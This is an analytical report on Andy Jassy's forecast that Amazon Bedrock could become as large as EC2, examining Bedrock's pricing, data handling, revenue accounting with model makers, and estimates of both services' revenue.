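# Andy Jassy's forecast that Amazon Bedrock could become as big as EC2

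## What Jassy said and the two services being compared

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that runs artificial intelligence (AI) models for paying customers. Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2, is an older service that rents out computers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, sells both. On 29 October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that Bedrock could become as large as EC2. Amazon publishes revenue for AWS as a whole but not for either service, so outsiders cannot compare the two directly and have to test the forecast by examining its parts.

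Jassy made the remark on the conference call about Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2026. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, a report for the trade publication CRN, paraphrased him as saying that Bedrock "could become as large as" EC2 as companies adopt several AI models and try to avoid lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier that is hard to leave. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, put in quotation marks a few words that translate as "could be as big as EC2", and took them as a comment on Bedrock's long-term potential. Wallstreetcn also printed an AI-assisted translation of Jassy's prepared remarks. The passage on Bedrock includes growth figures and newly added models but no comparison with EC2, so Jassy probably made the comparison later in the call, in answer to an analyst.

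Jassy's reason, by Millward's account, was that customers want to choose among competing models without giving up security, controls or the freedom to change supplier. Two decades in technology had taught Jassy "that there is not one tool to rule the world". This matters for Bedrock's potential size because Bedrock sells many companies' models through one service. If a single model won most of the market, its maker could sell to customers directly, and Bedrock would have less to offer.

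### EC2 and Bedrock

AWS launched EC2 in 2006. Until then, a company that needed more computing power generally bought machines or leased them for long periods, and found somewhere to put them. AWS instead used software to divide the computers in its data centers into virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer. Customers could start one over the internet and pay for the time it ran. The Stack's *Matt Garman* quotes Jeff Barr of AWS, who told readers in 2006 that their applications would run on a "virtual CPU". The customer chooses the size of the machine and what to install on it. Some EC2 machines have only ordinary processors, while others have accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's own Trainium.

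The Stack calls EC2 AWS's longtime bread and butter, which is partly why the comparison is bold. EC2 is also the clearest example of AWS's practice of selling basic components for customers to assemble. The Stack reports that Jassy, on an October 2025 call, described the early components as "compute and storage and database", of which EC2 was the compute. Comparing Bedrock to EC2 implies that running AI models could become as ordinary and as large a purchase as renting a computer.

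An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters by processing large amounts of text or other data. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer. Bedrock is mainly an inference service. A customer's software sends a request, AWS runs the chosen model on machines the customer never sees, and AWS sends back the answer. Both the request and the answer consist of tokens, which are units of text that are often only part of a word. The industry measures model use in tokens and usually bills by the token. On a call in April 2026, Jassy described most work with models up to that point as "tokens in and tokens out", according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

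AWS made Bedrock generally available in 2023. That October, *Amazon's big Bedrock bet* (Jones, 2023), an edition of Fortune's technology newsletter, described it as the cloud division's wager on generative AI. The list of models has grown a great deal since. On the April 2026 call, Jassy named Anthropic, Meta's Llama and Mistral as already present and said AWS had added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the day before. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed more additions, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and models from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's dealings with the companies that resell and install its services, said in an interview for *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) that Bedrock had more than a hundred models.

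The two services can do the same job. An insurer that wants a short summary of every claim letter could rent an EC2 machine with an accelerator, install an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and pay for every hour the machine runs, whether or not any letters arrive. Or it could send each letter to Bedrock with an instruction to summarize it, and let AWS run the machines. The money presumably counts as EC2 revenue in the first case and Bedrock revenue in the second, though the summaries may be identical. The EC2 option is not available for every model, since companies such as Anthropic do not release their models' parameters.

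AWS customers also run inference outside Bedrock. In a text Amazon published earlier in 2026, Jassy calls Bedrock AWS's "primary" inference service, which allows for others. Some of Bedrock's growth may come from work that would otherwise have run on rented EC2 machines, and some customers may move from Bedrock to EC2 once they are large enough to manage the machines themselves.

Bedrock has also expanded beyond single requests to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by repeatedly calling a model and other software tools. In addition to tokens, customers can buy Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running agents, including memory, identity and monitoring. In April 2026 AWS began a preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, which it developed with OpenAI.

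### The same forecast a year earlier

Jassy had already made the comparison on the call of 30 October 2025. He said AWS was building Bedrock to be the world's biggest inference engine, and that he and his colleagues believed that in the long run it "could be as big a business for AWS as EC2" (*AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). The Stack reported that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, used the same words in a LinkedIn post that day.

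Some coverage was more definite than Jassy had been. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* promised an explanation of why Bedrock "will become as big as" EC2. Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* went further and put "will be as big a business" inside a direct quotation. It also begins Jassy's remark about Bedrock with "Starting with Trainium3" (Trainium3 is an Amazon chip), but in the transcript, those words belong to the previous sentence, about making room for more chip customers.

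The transcript may be wrong too, since it contains errors such as "QuickSleep" for Quick Suite, an Amazon office product. Garman's post is better evidence because Garman wrote it down, and it uses "could". So does the summary at the head of MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold Amazon to the forecast. In 2025 Jassy expressed a belief about what was possible and gave no date, and the accounts of the 2026 call do not make the forecast any firmer.

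The argument around the forecast did change. In 2025 Jassy made the forecast while discussing supply, just after talking about electrical power, data centers and the demand for Trainium, and just before saying that most of the tokens in Bedrock already ran on Trainium chips. A listener would have taken it as a claim that AWS could run models at great scale, and on chips of its own design. By October 2026 the stated reason was that customers would want many models and would not want to be tied to one maker.

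Jassy had also made the second argument before, but without the forecast. On the call of 29 April 2026, Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, asked how much difference OpenAI's models would make to Bedrock. Jassy replied that customers always want choice and that "there is not one tool to rule the world", a line that came up again in October. He did not mention EC2's size in that answer or in the part of his prepared remarks about Bedrock that day. Borno made nearly the same point, that "there isn't one model to rule them all", in the interview published on 12 October 2026, a little over two weeks before the third-quarter call.

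The October 2026 statement combined a year-old forecast with an argument AWS executives had been making for months, rather than responding to a new finding about the market. Jassy did have a stronger record to cite by then. He said that Bedrock's token volume had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, and called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history. Those are Amazon's own figures, and they show how fast Bedrock is growing but not how big it is.

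### What the forecast leaves open

Jassy set no date for his Bedrock forecast. In 2025 he said only "in the long run", so no single year's result could prove the forecast wrong. He was more specific about AWS as a whole. In Amazon's results statement, he projected growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. On the call, he said AWS would become a business of more than $1 trillion in five to ten years, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

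Jassy also did not say how he was measuring size. Revenue is the most likely measure, since he spoke in 2025 of "as big a business" and habitually ranks AWS's services by revenue. On the October 2026 call, for instance, he said that Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of code on demand, had passed an annualized run rate of $1 billion. A run rate is a recent period's revenue extended over a full year, usually by multiplying the latest quarter by four. AWS's third-quarter revenue of $46.0 billion, for example, gives a run rate of $184 billion.

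Profit would be a different and perhaps harder test, because AWS may have to share what it charges for other companies' models with those companies, while EC2 mostly rents out machines that AWS controls. Usage is even harder to compare, because Bedrock measures it in tokens and EC2 in machine time, and there is no natural way to convert between them. One could compare the chips or electricity each service uses, but nothing in Jassy's reported words suggests that he had this in mind.

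The largest gap in the forecast is that "as large as EC2" might mean EC2's size now or its size when Bedrock catches up. The second would be much harder to reach. AWS's run rate was $132 billion when Jassy first made the forecast and $184 billion when he repeated it a year later. If EC2 grew at the same rate as the rest of AWS, which nobody outside Amazon can confirm, the target rose by nearly 40% in that year. Two more years of 40% growth would make EC2 1.96 times its present size. Jassy's prepared remarks give some reason to expect the target to keep rising, because he said that revenue from core computing and storage, AWS's business outside AI, was growing at its fastest pace in years. His 2025 wording, which refers to the long run, fits the second meaning better but does not settle the question.

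The comparison also depends on what Amazon counts as part of each service. If it counts AgentCore and Managed Agents as part of Bedrock, as their names suggest, Bedrock's total includes some ordinary computing as well as inference. If EC2's total includes every accelerator that AI companies rent by the hour, part of EC2 is an AI business, growing for some of the same reasons as Bedrock. Amazon could change both totals by counting a product under one service instead of the other, even if customers used it exactly as before.

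The forecast is still meaningful, but all this limits what Amazon has committed itself to. Both October calls opened with the standard warning that executives' comments include forward-looking statements and that results may differ materially. Amazon's formal guidance, which investors measure it against each quarter, covers company-wide sales and operating profit.

On the more demanding reading of Jassy's forecast, Bedrock has to catch up with EC2, a very large business that is itself growing quickly. Customers would have to keep using several models and buy them through AWS, when they could often buy from the makers or another cloud company. Agents would have to multiply the requests that each customer sends, and enough of the resulting money would have to go to Bedrock rather than to the EC2 machines where agents do much of their other work. If tokens get cheaper, usage has to rise faster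 than the price falls, and Amazon's own chips have to keep the cost of each token below what AWS can charge. All of this depends on data centers that AWS has yet to build, and Amazon is already spending more cash than its operations bring in.

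## How Bedrock runs a model and earns money from it

### The path of a request

Suppose the insurer with the claim letters uses Bedrock. For each letter, its software sends AWS a message containing the letter, an instruction to summarize it and the name of a model. Bedrock checks whether the insurer's account has permission to use that model before sending the model the letter and instruction. The insurer's administrators set many of these permissions.

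One of them concerns what AWS may keep. *Data retention*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, lists settings from no storage to storage with human review by AWS staff, and each model requires a minimum setting. If the insurer has ruled out storage and its software requests a model that requires it, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error. Administrators can fix the setting for the whole company so that no project can relax it.

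Customers can also add AWS safeguards that filter unwanted content, detect personal information, and check answers using a feature called Automated Reasoning, which AWS markets as a way to reduce false statements. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock's own automated systems look for uses that break AWS's rules or the model maker's, and Bedrock may refuse a request if it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image.

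AWS then passes the request to machines that hold the chosen model. AWS keeps a separate account for each model maker in each region where it offers Bedrock, according to AWS documentation that a user quoted on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. After the maker delivers its model, Bedrock copies the model and the software that runs it into that account. A customer can also allow AWS to use machines in other regions, in which case AWS stores any text it retains in the region where it processed the request.

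The model processes the letter and the instruction, then produces the summary one token at a time. Bedrock returns the summary and counts the input and output tokens. The insurer can see these counts in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, along with the service tier that handled the request, which affects the price.

Companies that make models have no access to the accounts where Bedrock runs them, so Anthropic, for example, cannot read the letter an insurer sends to Claude through Bedrock, the summary Claude returns, or the logs.

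AWS keeps more customer data than some of its help pages suggest. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, an AWS help article, states that Bedrock does not store what customers send or receive, but that is no longer true of every model. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption, and its staff may read messages that automated classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged messages. AWS explains that Anthropic, which makes the Fable models, requires human review as a condition of access. Anthropic cannot see the traffic itself, so it has in effect made AWS check how customers use these models.

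AWS also changed its data-sharing policy within a few months. In a June 2026 version of its manual, AWS described a setting that let it share customers' data with model makers, and required it for certain models. By October, AWS had labeled the setting "legacy" and said it does not share content with model makers "today". A company that chooses Bedrock for privacy is relying on a practice that AWS could change again.

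### Ways of paying

The simplest way to buy is by the token, with no commitment. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* pricing page listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5.50 per million input tokens and $33 per million output tokens in AWS's Virginia region. (OpenAI's GPT-6 models arrived on Bedrock later.) Google's Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open-weight model, cost $0.14 and $0.40. Output costs more because a model can process its whole prompt at once but has to produce its answer one token at a time.

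AWS charges more for requests that need fast answers and less for those that can wait. In November 2025 it added Priority and Flex tiers to the standard one, announcing them in *Amazon Bedrock introduces Priority and Flex inference service tiers* (2025). Priority requests go ahead of the others, while Flex requests may have to wait. For many open-weight models, Priority costs 75% more than the standard tier and Flex costs 50% less. AWS's *Capacity and Performance* warns that Flex offers only best-effort availability, with no service guarantee. Customers can also submit a large batch of requests together and collect the answers later, at half the standard price for selected models.

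Another saving comes from text that a customer sends repeatedly. The insurer might attach the same long set of rules for what a summary must contain to every letter. Bedrock can store the results of processing those rules in a cache and reuse them, so the model does not have to process the rules again each time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AWS charged $6.875 per million tokens to write text to the cache, a quarter more than for ordinary input, and $0.55 to read it back, a tenth of the ordinary price.

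Say the insurer receives 100,000 letters in a 30-day month. The rules take up 3,000 tokens, an average letter 1,500 and a summary 300. If the insurer uses GPT-5.6 Sol at the standard tier and has to write the rules to the cache again every half hour, the bill comes to about $2,010.

| Item | Tokens in the month | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, read from the cache | 300 million | $0.55 | $165 |
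| Rules, written to the cache | about 4 million | $6.875 | about $30 |
| Letters | 150 million | $5.50 | $825 |
| Summaries | 30 million | $33.00 | $990 |
| Total | about 484 million | | about $2,010 |

Without the cache, the insurer would pay $3,465. The summaries make up 6% of the tokens and about half the bill, while the cached rules make up more than 60% of the tokens and only 8% of the bill. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to revenue, and Jassy's 17-fold rise in Bedrock's tokens need not mean a similar rise in sales.

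The choice of model affects the price even more. If Gemma 4 31B wrote good enough summaries, the same month's work would cost $75 at the standard tier without caching, and $37.50 on Flex. AWS could therefore earn between $37.50 and $3,465 for the same letters and summaries of the same length.

Large customers can reserve capacity instead. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes a Reserved tier, in which a customer commits for one or three months and pays a fixed monthly price for each thousand tokens per minute. Usage above the reserved capacity goes to the standard tier. The smallest reservation is 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens a minute. Without caching, that is enough for about 22 of the insurer's letters a minute, but only two or three arrive on average, so most of the reservation would go unused. A reservation might make sense for a bank that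 answers customers' questions all day.

Reserved capacity resembles renting a machine, because the customer pays whether or not it sends any requests. Some Bedrock services are also priced by the hour, so a customer who pays by the hour isn't necessarily using EC2. For example, training a custom version of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model, cost $80 an hour in August.

### When renting a machine is cheaper

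Running Gemma on a rented EC2 machine would save the insurer money only if it had enough letters to process each hour. At Bedrock's standard price, a letter with its rules and summary costs 0.075 cents, or 75 cents per thousand. The two options cost the same when the number of letters an hour equals the machine's hourly rent divided by the price per letter.

EC2 rents vary widely with the type of machine, so the hourly rents below are round assumptions rather than AWS's prices.

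| Assumed rent per hour | Letters per hour to match Bedrock's standard price | Letters per hour to match Flex | Letters per 30-day month at the standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6,667 | 13,333 | 4.8 million |
| $10 | 13,333 | 26,667 | 9.6 million |
| $50 | 66,667 | 133,333 | 48 million |

The last column assumes that the machine runs day and night. At $10 an hour, the insurer would need 9.6 million letters a month for renting to break even, or nearly four every second. It has only 100,000 a month. It could instead save up its letters and run the machine only when it had a batch to process. To spend less than the $75 Bedrock charges, it would have to process all 100,000 in under seven and a half hours of rented time, including the time the machine takes to start and load the model.

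Renting is cheaper only if the machine can also process letters at the break-even rate. If a machine that rents for $10 an hour can manage only 10,000 letters an hour, each letter costs 0.1 cents even when the machine is never idle, and renting is more expensive than Bedrock at any volume. If it can manage 30,000, renting is cheaper for a customer that keeps it at least 45% busy. The result depends on the machine, the model and how well the customer's engineers set them up. The engineers' salaries also add to the cost of renting.

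AWS has an advantage because it serves many customers. When one insurer's letters stop coming at night, another customer's requests can use the same machines. A customer with machines to itself has to pay for them even when they sit idle, and has to pay for enough of them to handle its busiest hours.

If the insurer instead uses GPT-5.6 Sol at about two cents a letter, its bill for about 360,000 letters a month would match the $7,200 cost of renting a $10-an-hour machine all month. Above that volume, renting a machine to run Gemma would cost less than using Sol. But nearly all the saving would come from the cheaper model, and the insurer could get it without leaving Bedrock, where Gemma would summarize 360,000 letters for $270.

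Renting machines on EC2 makes the most sense for customers who have enough steady work to keep the machines busy, or who want to run their own model in their own way. The biggest users of open-weight models have the most reason to move from Bedrock to EC2 to save money, while small customers have little. Bedrock would also lose the most revenue if those biggest users left.

### Which service gets the revenue

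A company that calls Claude through Bedrock is a Bedrock customer, while a laboratory that rents Trainium machines to train or run its own models is an EC2 customer. The chips may be identical, and AWS could move a rack of them from one use to the other, so the same chip can count toward either Bedrock or EC2 in Jassy's comparison.

AWS sells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, and Anthropic has committed to buying chips and cloud services from Amazon, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The commitment is at least $110 billion from May 2026 through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), an article on the registration statement Anthropic filed in October before listing its shares. That averages $11 billion a year. Any part spent on renting machines presumably counts as EC2 revenue.

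If the insurer stopped buying Claude through Bedrock and signed a contract with Anthropic instead, Anthropic might answer its requests on Trainium machines rented from AWS. AWS would lose a Bedrock sale but still collect rent for the machines, probably under EC2. That would make Jassy's forecast less likely to come true, because Bedrock would be smaller and EC2 larger, even if AWS as a whole lost little. Conversely, if customers who buy directly from AI companies moved to Bedrock, Bedrock could grow relative to EC2 without bringing AWS much new business.

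It is less clear how Amazon accounts for the machines that Bedrock uses. In his latest letter to shareholders, published in 2026, Jassy wrote that Amazon was "currently only monetizing our chips through EC2". Taken literally, this is consistent with Bedrock's heavy use of Trainium only if Amazon counts Bedrock as an EC2 customer or excludes it from the chips' revenue. Jassy may have been speaking loosely, since he was contrasting Amazon with companies that sell their chips outright.

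Companies often keep internal accounts in which one department charges another. If EC2 charges Bedrock for machines, and Jassy was thinking of such internal figures, EC2's total would grow whenever Bedrock's did, and some money would be counted in both. Amazon's published results can count that money only once, because payments within a company are not revenue.

### How AWS and the model makers divide the money

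When a customer spends $100 on another company's model, AWS does not keep all of it. How much AWS counts as revenue depends on which company is the seller for accounting purposes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, on the distinction between a principal and an agent. The principal controls the customer relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product, while an agent arranges the sale for someone else.

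A principal records the full price as revenue and what it pays the other company as a cost, which is called gross accounting. An agent records only its own fee as revenue, which is called net accounting. If AWS's fee is $16 and both companies agree on who the principal is, they record the $100 as follows.

| | AWS is the principal | The model maker is the principal |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's revenue | $100 | $16 |
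| AWS's cost for the maker's share | $84 | $0 |
| What AWS keeps, before other costs | $16 | $16 |
| The maker's revenue | $84 | $100 |
| The maker's cost for AWS's fee | $0 | $16 |

In both cases, the customer pays the same amount and each company keeps the same amount, but AWS's revenue is more than six times as large in one as in the other.

The $16 is close to what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google on average for distribution. In September 2026 Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors. According to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), an account of the Reuters report for Wallstreetcn, Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through the two companies' clouds in 2025, or 47% of its revenue. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents per dollar of those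 sales.

A separate Axios report supports the calculation. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower the company's revenue by 6% to 10%. Taking 16% off 47% of its revenue would lower the total by about 8%, which is within that range.

The 16 cents is an average for the two clouds, so Amazon's rate could be higher or lower. It is also a 2025 figure, from before most of Anthropic's growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reported that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier. According to EconoTimes, cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of it, or about $7.8 billion. If the average fee was still 16 cents per dollar, the cloud companies' share was about $1.25 billion. The reported figures do not show Amazon's part of either amount.

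Anthropic's amended filing in November made the question more important. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than in the whole first half. If the cloud companies' share of sales stayed near one half, customers spent more than $8 billion through them in those three months, and the choice between gross and net accounting would have changed their combined revenue by almost $7 billion.

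Anthropic regards itself as the principal because it sets prices and is responsible for delivering the service. It therefore counts the full price as its own revenue and records the cloud providers' fees as a marketing cost. If Amazon agrees, AWS counts only its fee as revenue, and a customer spending $100 on Claude adds about $16 to Bedrock's revenue at the average rate.

How Bedrock works partly supports each side. AWS runs the machines, controls access to them and can suspend customers, and Anthropic cannot see the requests. That makes AWS look like the company delivering the service. But Anthropic decides which customers may use its Claude models on Bedrock without AWS retaining their data, so it keeps some control over the terms. McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and how they argue their case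 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the analyst firm Futurum Group expected the SEC to focus on this point when it reviewed Anthropic's filing.

AWS may earn more than the fee from a Claude sale, because somebody has to pay for running the model. Across its whole business, Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, by Rijo's account. That figure covers much more than Bedrock, but it suggests that a fee of 16 cents would not cover the cost of the computing. Anthropic may therefore pay AWS separately for the computing behind Bedrock's Claude sales. The published figures don't show whether Amazon would count that payment as Bedrock revenue, because it comes from Bedrock requests, or as EC2 revenue, because it pays for machines.

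Amazon also collects some of Anthropic's payments from customers. According to 龙, customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it had a contract with the customer. Although Amazon cannot show Anthropic what customers write to Claude, Anthropic warned that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote its models.

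OpenAI's terms with AWS could be quite different. According to Axios, OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, which implies that it sees the partner as the principal. Reuters reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. If OpenAI treats Bedrock sales the way it treats those Microsoft sales, and Amazon agrees, AWS would book the full $100 that a customer spends on GPT. AWS should also book the full price for Amazon's own Nova models, which have no outside maker to share it with. AWS may also keep all the revenue from an open-weight model, unless the model's license or a separate agreement requires a payment.

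The rate Amazon charges Anthropic, its terms with OpenAI and other model makers, and the method it uses for each of them are undisclosed. Bedrock's revenue may mix the two methods. If so, a customer who moved $100 of spending from Claude to GPT could raise Bedrock's reported revenue by $84 without spending more.

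## How large the two services are and how fast Bedrock would have to grow

Amazon's figures set an upper limit on Bedrock's revenue, and one analyst firm has estimated how far below that limit the actual revenue is. The best evidence for EC2's revenue comes from studies of customers' cloud bills. The results are rough, but they are enough to calculate how fast Bedrock would have to grow to catch up with EC2, and how much that rate depends on EC2's own growth.

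### The ceiling on Bedrock's revenue

AWS's run rate was $184 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39.3% higher than a year earlier. 鲍 noted that growth had sped up for six quarters in a row.

Amazon also occasionally gives a run rate for AWS's AI business, which apparently includes Bedrock, the accelerators that customers rent, and AI products such as Kiro, AWS's coding agent. In his shareholder letter, Jassy put it at over $15 billion for the first quarter. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that it had passed $25 billion by the second quarter.

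Coverage of the October call contains no newer total for AWS's AI run rate, but AWS's overall growth limits it. AWS's run rate rose by $15 billion between the second and third quarters. If AI accounted for the whole increase, its run rate reached about $40 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the rest of AWS was growing too. In the second quarter, AWS added $4.6 billion of quarterly revenue, or $18.4 billion at an annual rate, while AI's run rate rose by about $10 billion. That leaves about $8 billion for everything else. If the rest grew by the same amount in the third quarter, AI's run rate reached about $32 billion.

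Jassy said in October that inference made up "well over" half of AI revenue, according to Millward. That share is only a minimum, and AWS also sells inference outside Bedrock, so the statement does not lower the upper limit on Bedrock's run rate. Jassy also described Bedrock as a multibillion-dollar service, which implies at least about $2 billion. Amazon's statements are therefore consistent with a run rate anywhere between about $2 billion and $40 billion.

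### What the growth figures can show

Amazon has been much more willing to disclose growth rates. Besides the nearly 17-fold rise in Bedrock's tokens, it reported that Fortune 500 companies' spending on the service rose nearly sevenfold in the year to the third quarter.

The token figure covers all of Bedrock's customers, while the spending figure covers only the largest American companies. A start-up that sends billions of tokens to a cheap open-weight model adds to the first and not the second. Dividing spending by tokens gives a fall of almost 60%, but this is not a reliable measure of how the average price of a token changed. That would require tokens and spending for the same customers, which Amazon has not published.

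The Fortune 500 figure is the better guide to revenue because it measures money, but it leaves out start-ups, foreign companies and American companies too small for the list. AI companies that build products on other companies' models are often in one of those groups.

Jassy also said in July that all customers together had spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. If spending multiplies by the same factor g every quarter, spending in all earlier quarters adds up to 1/(g − 1) times spending in the latest one. The latest quarter can exceed that total only if g is greater than 2, so with steady growth, spending would have to more than double every quarter.

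Growth was uneven, though. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites quarterly growth of 60% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 170% in the first quarter of 2026, both from Amazon's calls. If spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 100, it was about 37 in the quarter before and 23 in the quarter before that. Those three quarters total 160, so spending in the second quarter of 2026 was at least 60% higher than in the first. Bedrock also had nearly two years of earlier sales. If those came to another 40, second-quarter spending had to be at least double the first quarter's.

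Token volume passed a similar milestone a quarter sooner. G2 Krishnamoorthy, an AWS vice president, told a conference in Shanghai that Bedrock processed more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous years combined, according to Caixin's *AWS：一季度Token量超历史总和 智能体爆发拐点已至* (2026). Part of the growth came from new customers. Bedrock had hundreds of thousands of customers by July, and had gained more in six months than in its first two years. Because so many are new, it isn't yet clear how much the newest ones will spend once they finish experimenting.

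### An estimate of Bedrock's revenue

Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated Bedrock's run rate at $5.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. They put its share of AWS's AI revenue at 37%, up from 9% a year earlier. The estimate relies on Amazon's figure of $15 billion for AWS's AI run rate, 37% of which is about $5.5 billion. The 37% share comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

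In May, before Amazon reported its second-quarter results, the firm also expected Bedrock's share to reach 53% in that quarter. Bedrock's share of the $25 billion that Amazon later announced would then be about $13 billion, or 2.4 times the first quarter's figure. That is consistent with Jassy's claim about customers' spending, which required growth of at least 60% and probably about 100%.

The same estimate of a $5.5 billion run rate in early 2026, after growth of 60% and then 170%, implies a run rate of about $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If all customers' spending then rose as fast as the Fortune 500's, Bedrock's run rate reached about $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue instead rose as fast as tokens, it reached about $22 billion.

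Bedrock's run rate is somewhat unlikely to be at either end of the $9 billion to $22 billion range. The low end is barely above the lowest plausible figure for the second quarter. The high end assumes that average revenue per token was the same as a year earlier, though token prices have been falling. About $15 billion is a reasonable middle estimate. If AI's run rate was about $32 billion and Bedrock still made up 53% of it, Bedrock's run rate would be about $17 billion.

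Bedrock could be much smaller if Amazon counts only its distribution fee on Claude as Bedrock revenue. Ontiveros and colleagues describe AWS as receiving both an infrastructure fee and a share of sales, and they estimate that 80% to 90% or more of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models. At the average of 16 cents per dollar, Amazon's and Google's combined fees on third-quarter Claude sales would be about $5 billion annualized, and Amazon would get only part of that. If Bedrock's revenue included only Amazon's part of these fees and sales of other models, its annual run rate might be closer to $5 billion than $15 billion.

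### An estimate of EC2's revenue

Vantage, a company that helps customers manage cloud spending, ranked AWS services by how much its users spent on each in August 2025 (Vantage, 2025). EC2 came first, and Bedrock was not in the top nine. Vantage warns that the ranking is biased because it includes only customers who have connected an AWS account to its product.

Several studies go further and give the share of spending that goes to computing:

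- Vantage (2023) found that rented machines such as EC2's took about 30% of customers' spending, whichever of the big clouds they used.
- ProsperOps (2024) found that computing took about half of the average AWS bill. It studied hundreds of organizations with more than $1.5 billion of computing a year, and counted Lambda and Fargate, a service for running packaged software, along with EC2.
- A larger ProsperOps study, which covered about $3 billion of AWS computing, put the share at over 60% and found that EC2 accounted for nearly 90% of it, according to TechTarget's *FinOps evolution evident in 2025 AWS compute usage study*.
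- In December 2025, computing took just under 49% of spending on all clouds by the customers in CloudZero's *Cloud Economics Pulse* (2026).

The table below multiplies these shares by AWS's run rate of $184 billion to convert them into revenue. Where a study covers all computing, EC2 is assumed to account for 90% of it.

| Study | EC2's share of spending | EC2's implied run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage, 2023 | 30% | $55 billion |
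| CloudZero, December 2025 | 44% | $81 billion |
| ProsperOps, 2024 | 45% | $83 billion |
| ProsperOps, 2025 | 54% | $99 billion |

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. ProsperOps sells a service that reduces the cost of AWS computing, so its customers probably buy a lot of computing. Vantage's figure is more than three years old. An average across customers also differs from a share of total revenue, because the average can give a small company's bill as much weight as a large one's.

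All these samples probably leave out the AI laboratories that rent accelerators by the tens of thousands. CloudZero's *AI Economics Pulse* (2026) reports that AI made up 6.67% of the sampled customers' cloud spending in May, and only 1.78% at the median company. At AWS, AI made up about 15% of revenue in the second quarter. Part of the difference may arise because the definitions differ and CloudZero includes other clouds. But the difference also suggests that a few very large customers, whose rented machines count toward EC2, buy much of AWS's AI computing.

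A range of $55 billion to $99 billion, with $80 billion as a working figure, is about as good as this evidence allows.

Amazon's chip business had a run rate of over $25 billion in the second quarter. If all of that came through EC2, as Jassy's letter implied, EC2 was at least that large. This minimum is too low to be useful, because EC2 also rents out a great many machines with other companies' chips.

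The three figures also cannot be added together. If a laboratory pays AWS $1 billion to rent Trainium machines, that payment presumably counts as AI, chip and EC2 revenue, so the total would include it three times.

### Why EC2 is a moving target

The growth of AWS's non-AI revenue gives some idea of how fast EC2 is growing. That revenue had a run rate of about $144 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, the run rate for all of AWS, including AI, was about $123 billion. AI revenue at least doubled over that year, so it was at most $12.5 billion at the start, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it was already 2% of AWS's revenue in early 2024. The rest of AWS must therefore have grown by between 19% and 30%.

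EC2 might have grown more slowly than that. In late 2025, CloudZero's customers were shifting a share of their budgets from computing to data and AI services.

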